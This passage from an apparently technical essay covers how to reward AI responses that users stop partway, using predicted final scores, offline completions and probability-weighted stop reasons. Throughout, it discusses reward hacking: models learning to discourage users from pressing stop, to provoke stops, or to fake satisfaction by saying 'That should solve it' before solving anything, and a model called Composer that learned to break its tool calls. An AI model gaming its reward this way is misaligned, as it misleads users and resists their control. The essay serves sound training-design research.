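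When this model picked the best of eight attempts at software repair tasks, the success rate was 15.9 points higher than with a random pick, counting only tasks where the choice could matter. Training on real data was essential, since models trained only on standard test tasks were no better than chance at telling real successes from real failures. Interrupted work doesn't end with the agent's signal that it has finished, so a developer would need to collect and label it separately.

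### Predicting or generating the rest

A developer can also estimate what the response would have scored if the user had let it finish. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for agents whose training runs end at a fixed time. Treating the end of a run as the end of the task teaches the agent that nothing after that point has any value. Their training target adds a prediction of the missing reward:

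$$\text{target}=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the task itself ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{if something else cut it short}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the latest reward, $\hat v(s')$ is the future reward predicted from the situation the agent has reached, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In one test, an agent on a grid lost one point per move and could reach a goal worth 50 points or one worth 20, but each training run lasted three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, but with the prediction added, it learned to head for the more valuable one. A simulated hopping robot trained in runs of 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million.

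For a response with a single score at the end and no discount, the reward becomes $\hat v(x,y_{\le\tau})$, the predicted final score given the text so far. Unlike masking, this still penalizes a wrong command that has made a good answer unlikely. The stop itself no longer lowers the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to keep the user from pressing the button.

Pardo and colleagues recommend using the prediction for interruptions that are not part of the task, such as a user stopping because the phone rings. But a user who stops because the answer is tedious is reacting to the model's work, and the prediction leaves out that reaction. This is why the slow preamble in the opening table gets an advantage of zero.

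Pardo and colleagues also note that the method needs reliable predictions. Zhou and colleagues' work on critics shows one way the predictions could go wrong. A predictor trained only on finished responses learns their average score and may be too optimistic about text that users tend to stop. It should also learn from stopped responses, but these have no final score unless someone judges them or generates the rest.

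Generating the rest is straightforward for text. The model continues from the stop $k$ times, and a judge scores each complete response:

$$r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(x,\,y_{\le\tau},\,z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is one continuation. With enough continuations, this measures the quantity that the prediction estimates, but it takes much more computation. For a coding agent, the developer must also restore the files and running programs to their state when the response stopped.

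Offline completion has a more basic weakness, because the judge scores text the user never saw. A response that saves its answer for the end gets full credit even if every user stops it before the answer appears. A response that gives a wrong command early and corrects it in the continuation may score well even though the user has already run the command. So while offline completion removes the model's incentive to discourage stops, the model is also no longer rewarded for getting to the point.

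Comparing how a conversation would continue with and without the stop can help recover some of that information. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* simulates both continuations and counts an interruption as worthwhile if it reduces the total number of tokens without making the result worse. An agent trained on these labels reduced communication by 32.2% with comparable or better results. A developer could use the same comparison to identify stops that saved the user from reading padding. However, all the participants in the paper were language models, so applying the method to chat would require a realistic simulation of the user.

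### Sorting stops by reason

The remaining option is to work out why the user stopped and choose the score accordingly. A satisfied stop could earn credit and a stop caused by an error could earn a penalty. Since the reason is often uncertain, the reward can be an average over the possibilities:

$$r=\sum_k P(k\mid\text{log})\,r_k$$

Here $k$ is a possible reason for the stop and $r_k$ is its score. If we estimate from the log a 50% chance that the user stopped the response because of an error (−1), a 30% chance that they were satisfied with what they had (+1) and a 20% chance that something else distracted them (0), the reward is −0.2.

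The closest tested case again involves length cutoffs. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained coding models and masked a cut-off response only if it contained no incorrect answer and its last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them, a simple test for repetition. They masked only a random share of the responses that qualified, and the rest kept their usual advantage.

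This selective masking was more stable than masking every cut-off response or none, and it led to higher final performance. Masking all of them produced a quick early gain followed by a rapid decline. Masking a smaller share slowed the early gain but led to a higher peak. Because the masked responses are chosen at random, running out of space doesn't reliably spare the model a penalty.

User stops are harder to classify than automatic ones. The user's next message may reveal the reason, but a user who leaves provides little evidence. Even with the surrounding session available, Anthropic's breakdown of interruptions listed reasons for only 68% of them. A model could also learn to make it look as if users stopped because they were satisfied, for example by announcing "That should solve it" before solving anything.

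Masking every unexplained stop would again give the model an incentive to provoke them. A developer could instead mask these responses only in the update, still count them in the expected reward, and track how often they occur on easy and hard prompts. If unexplained stops became more common only on hard prompts, the model might be learning to provoke them, much as Composer learned to break its tool calls.
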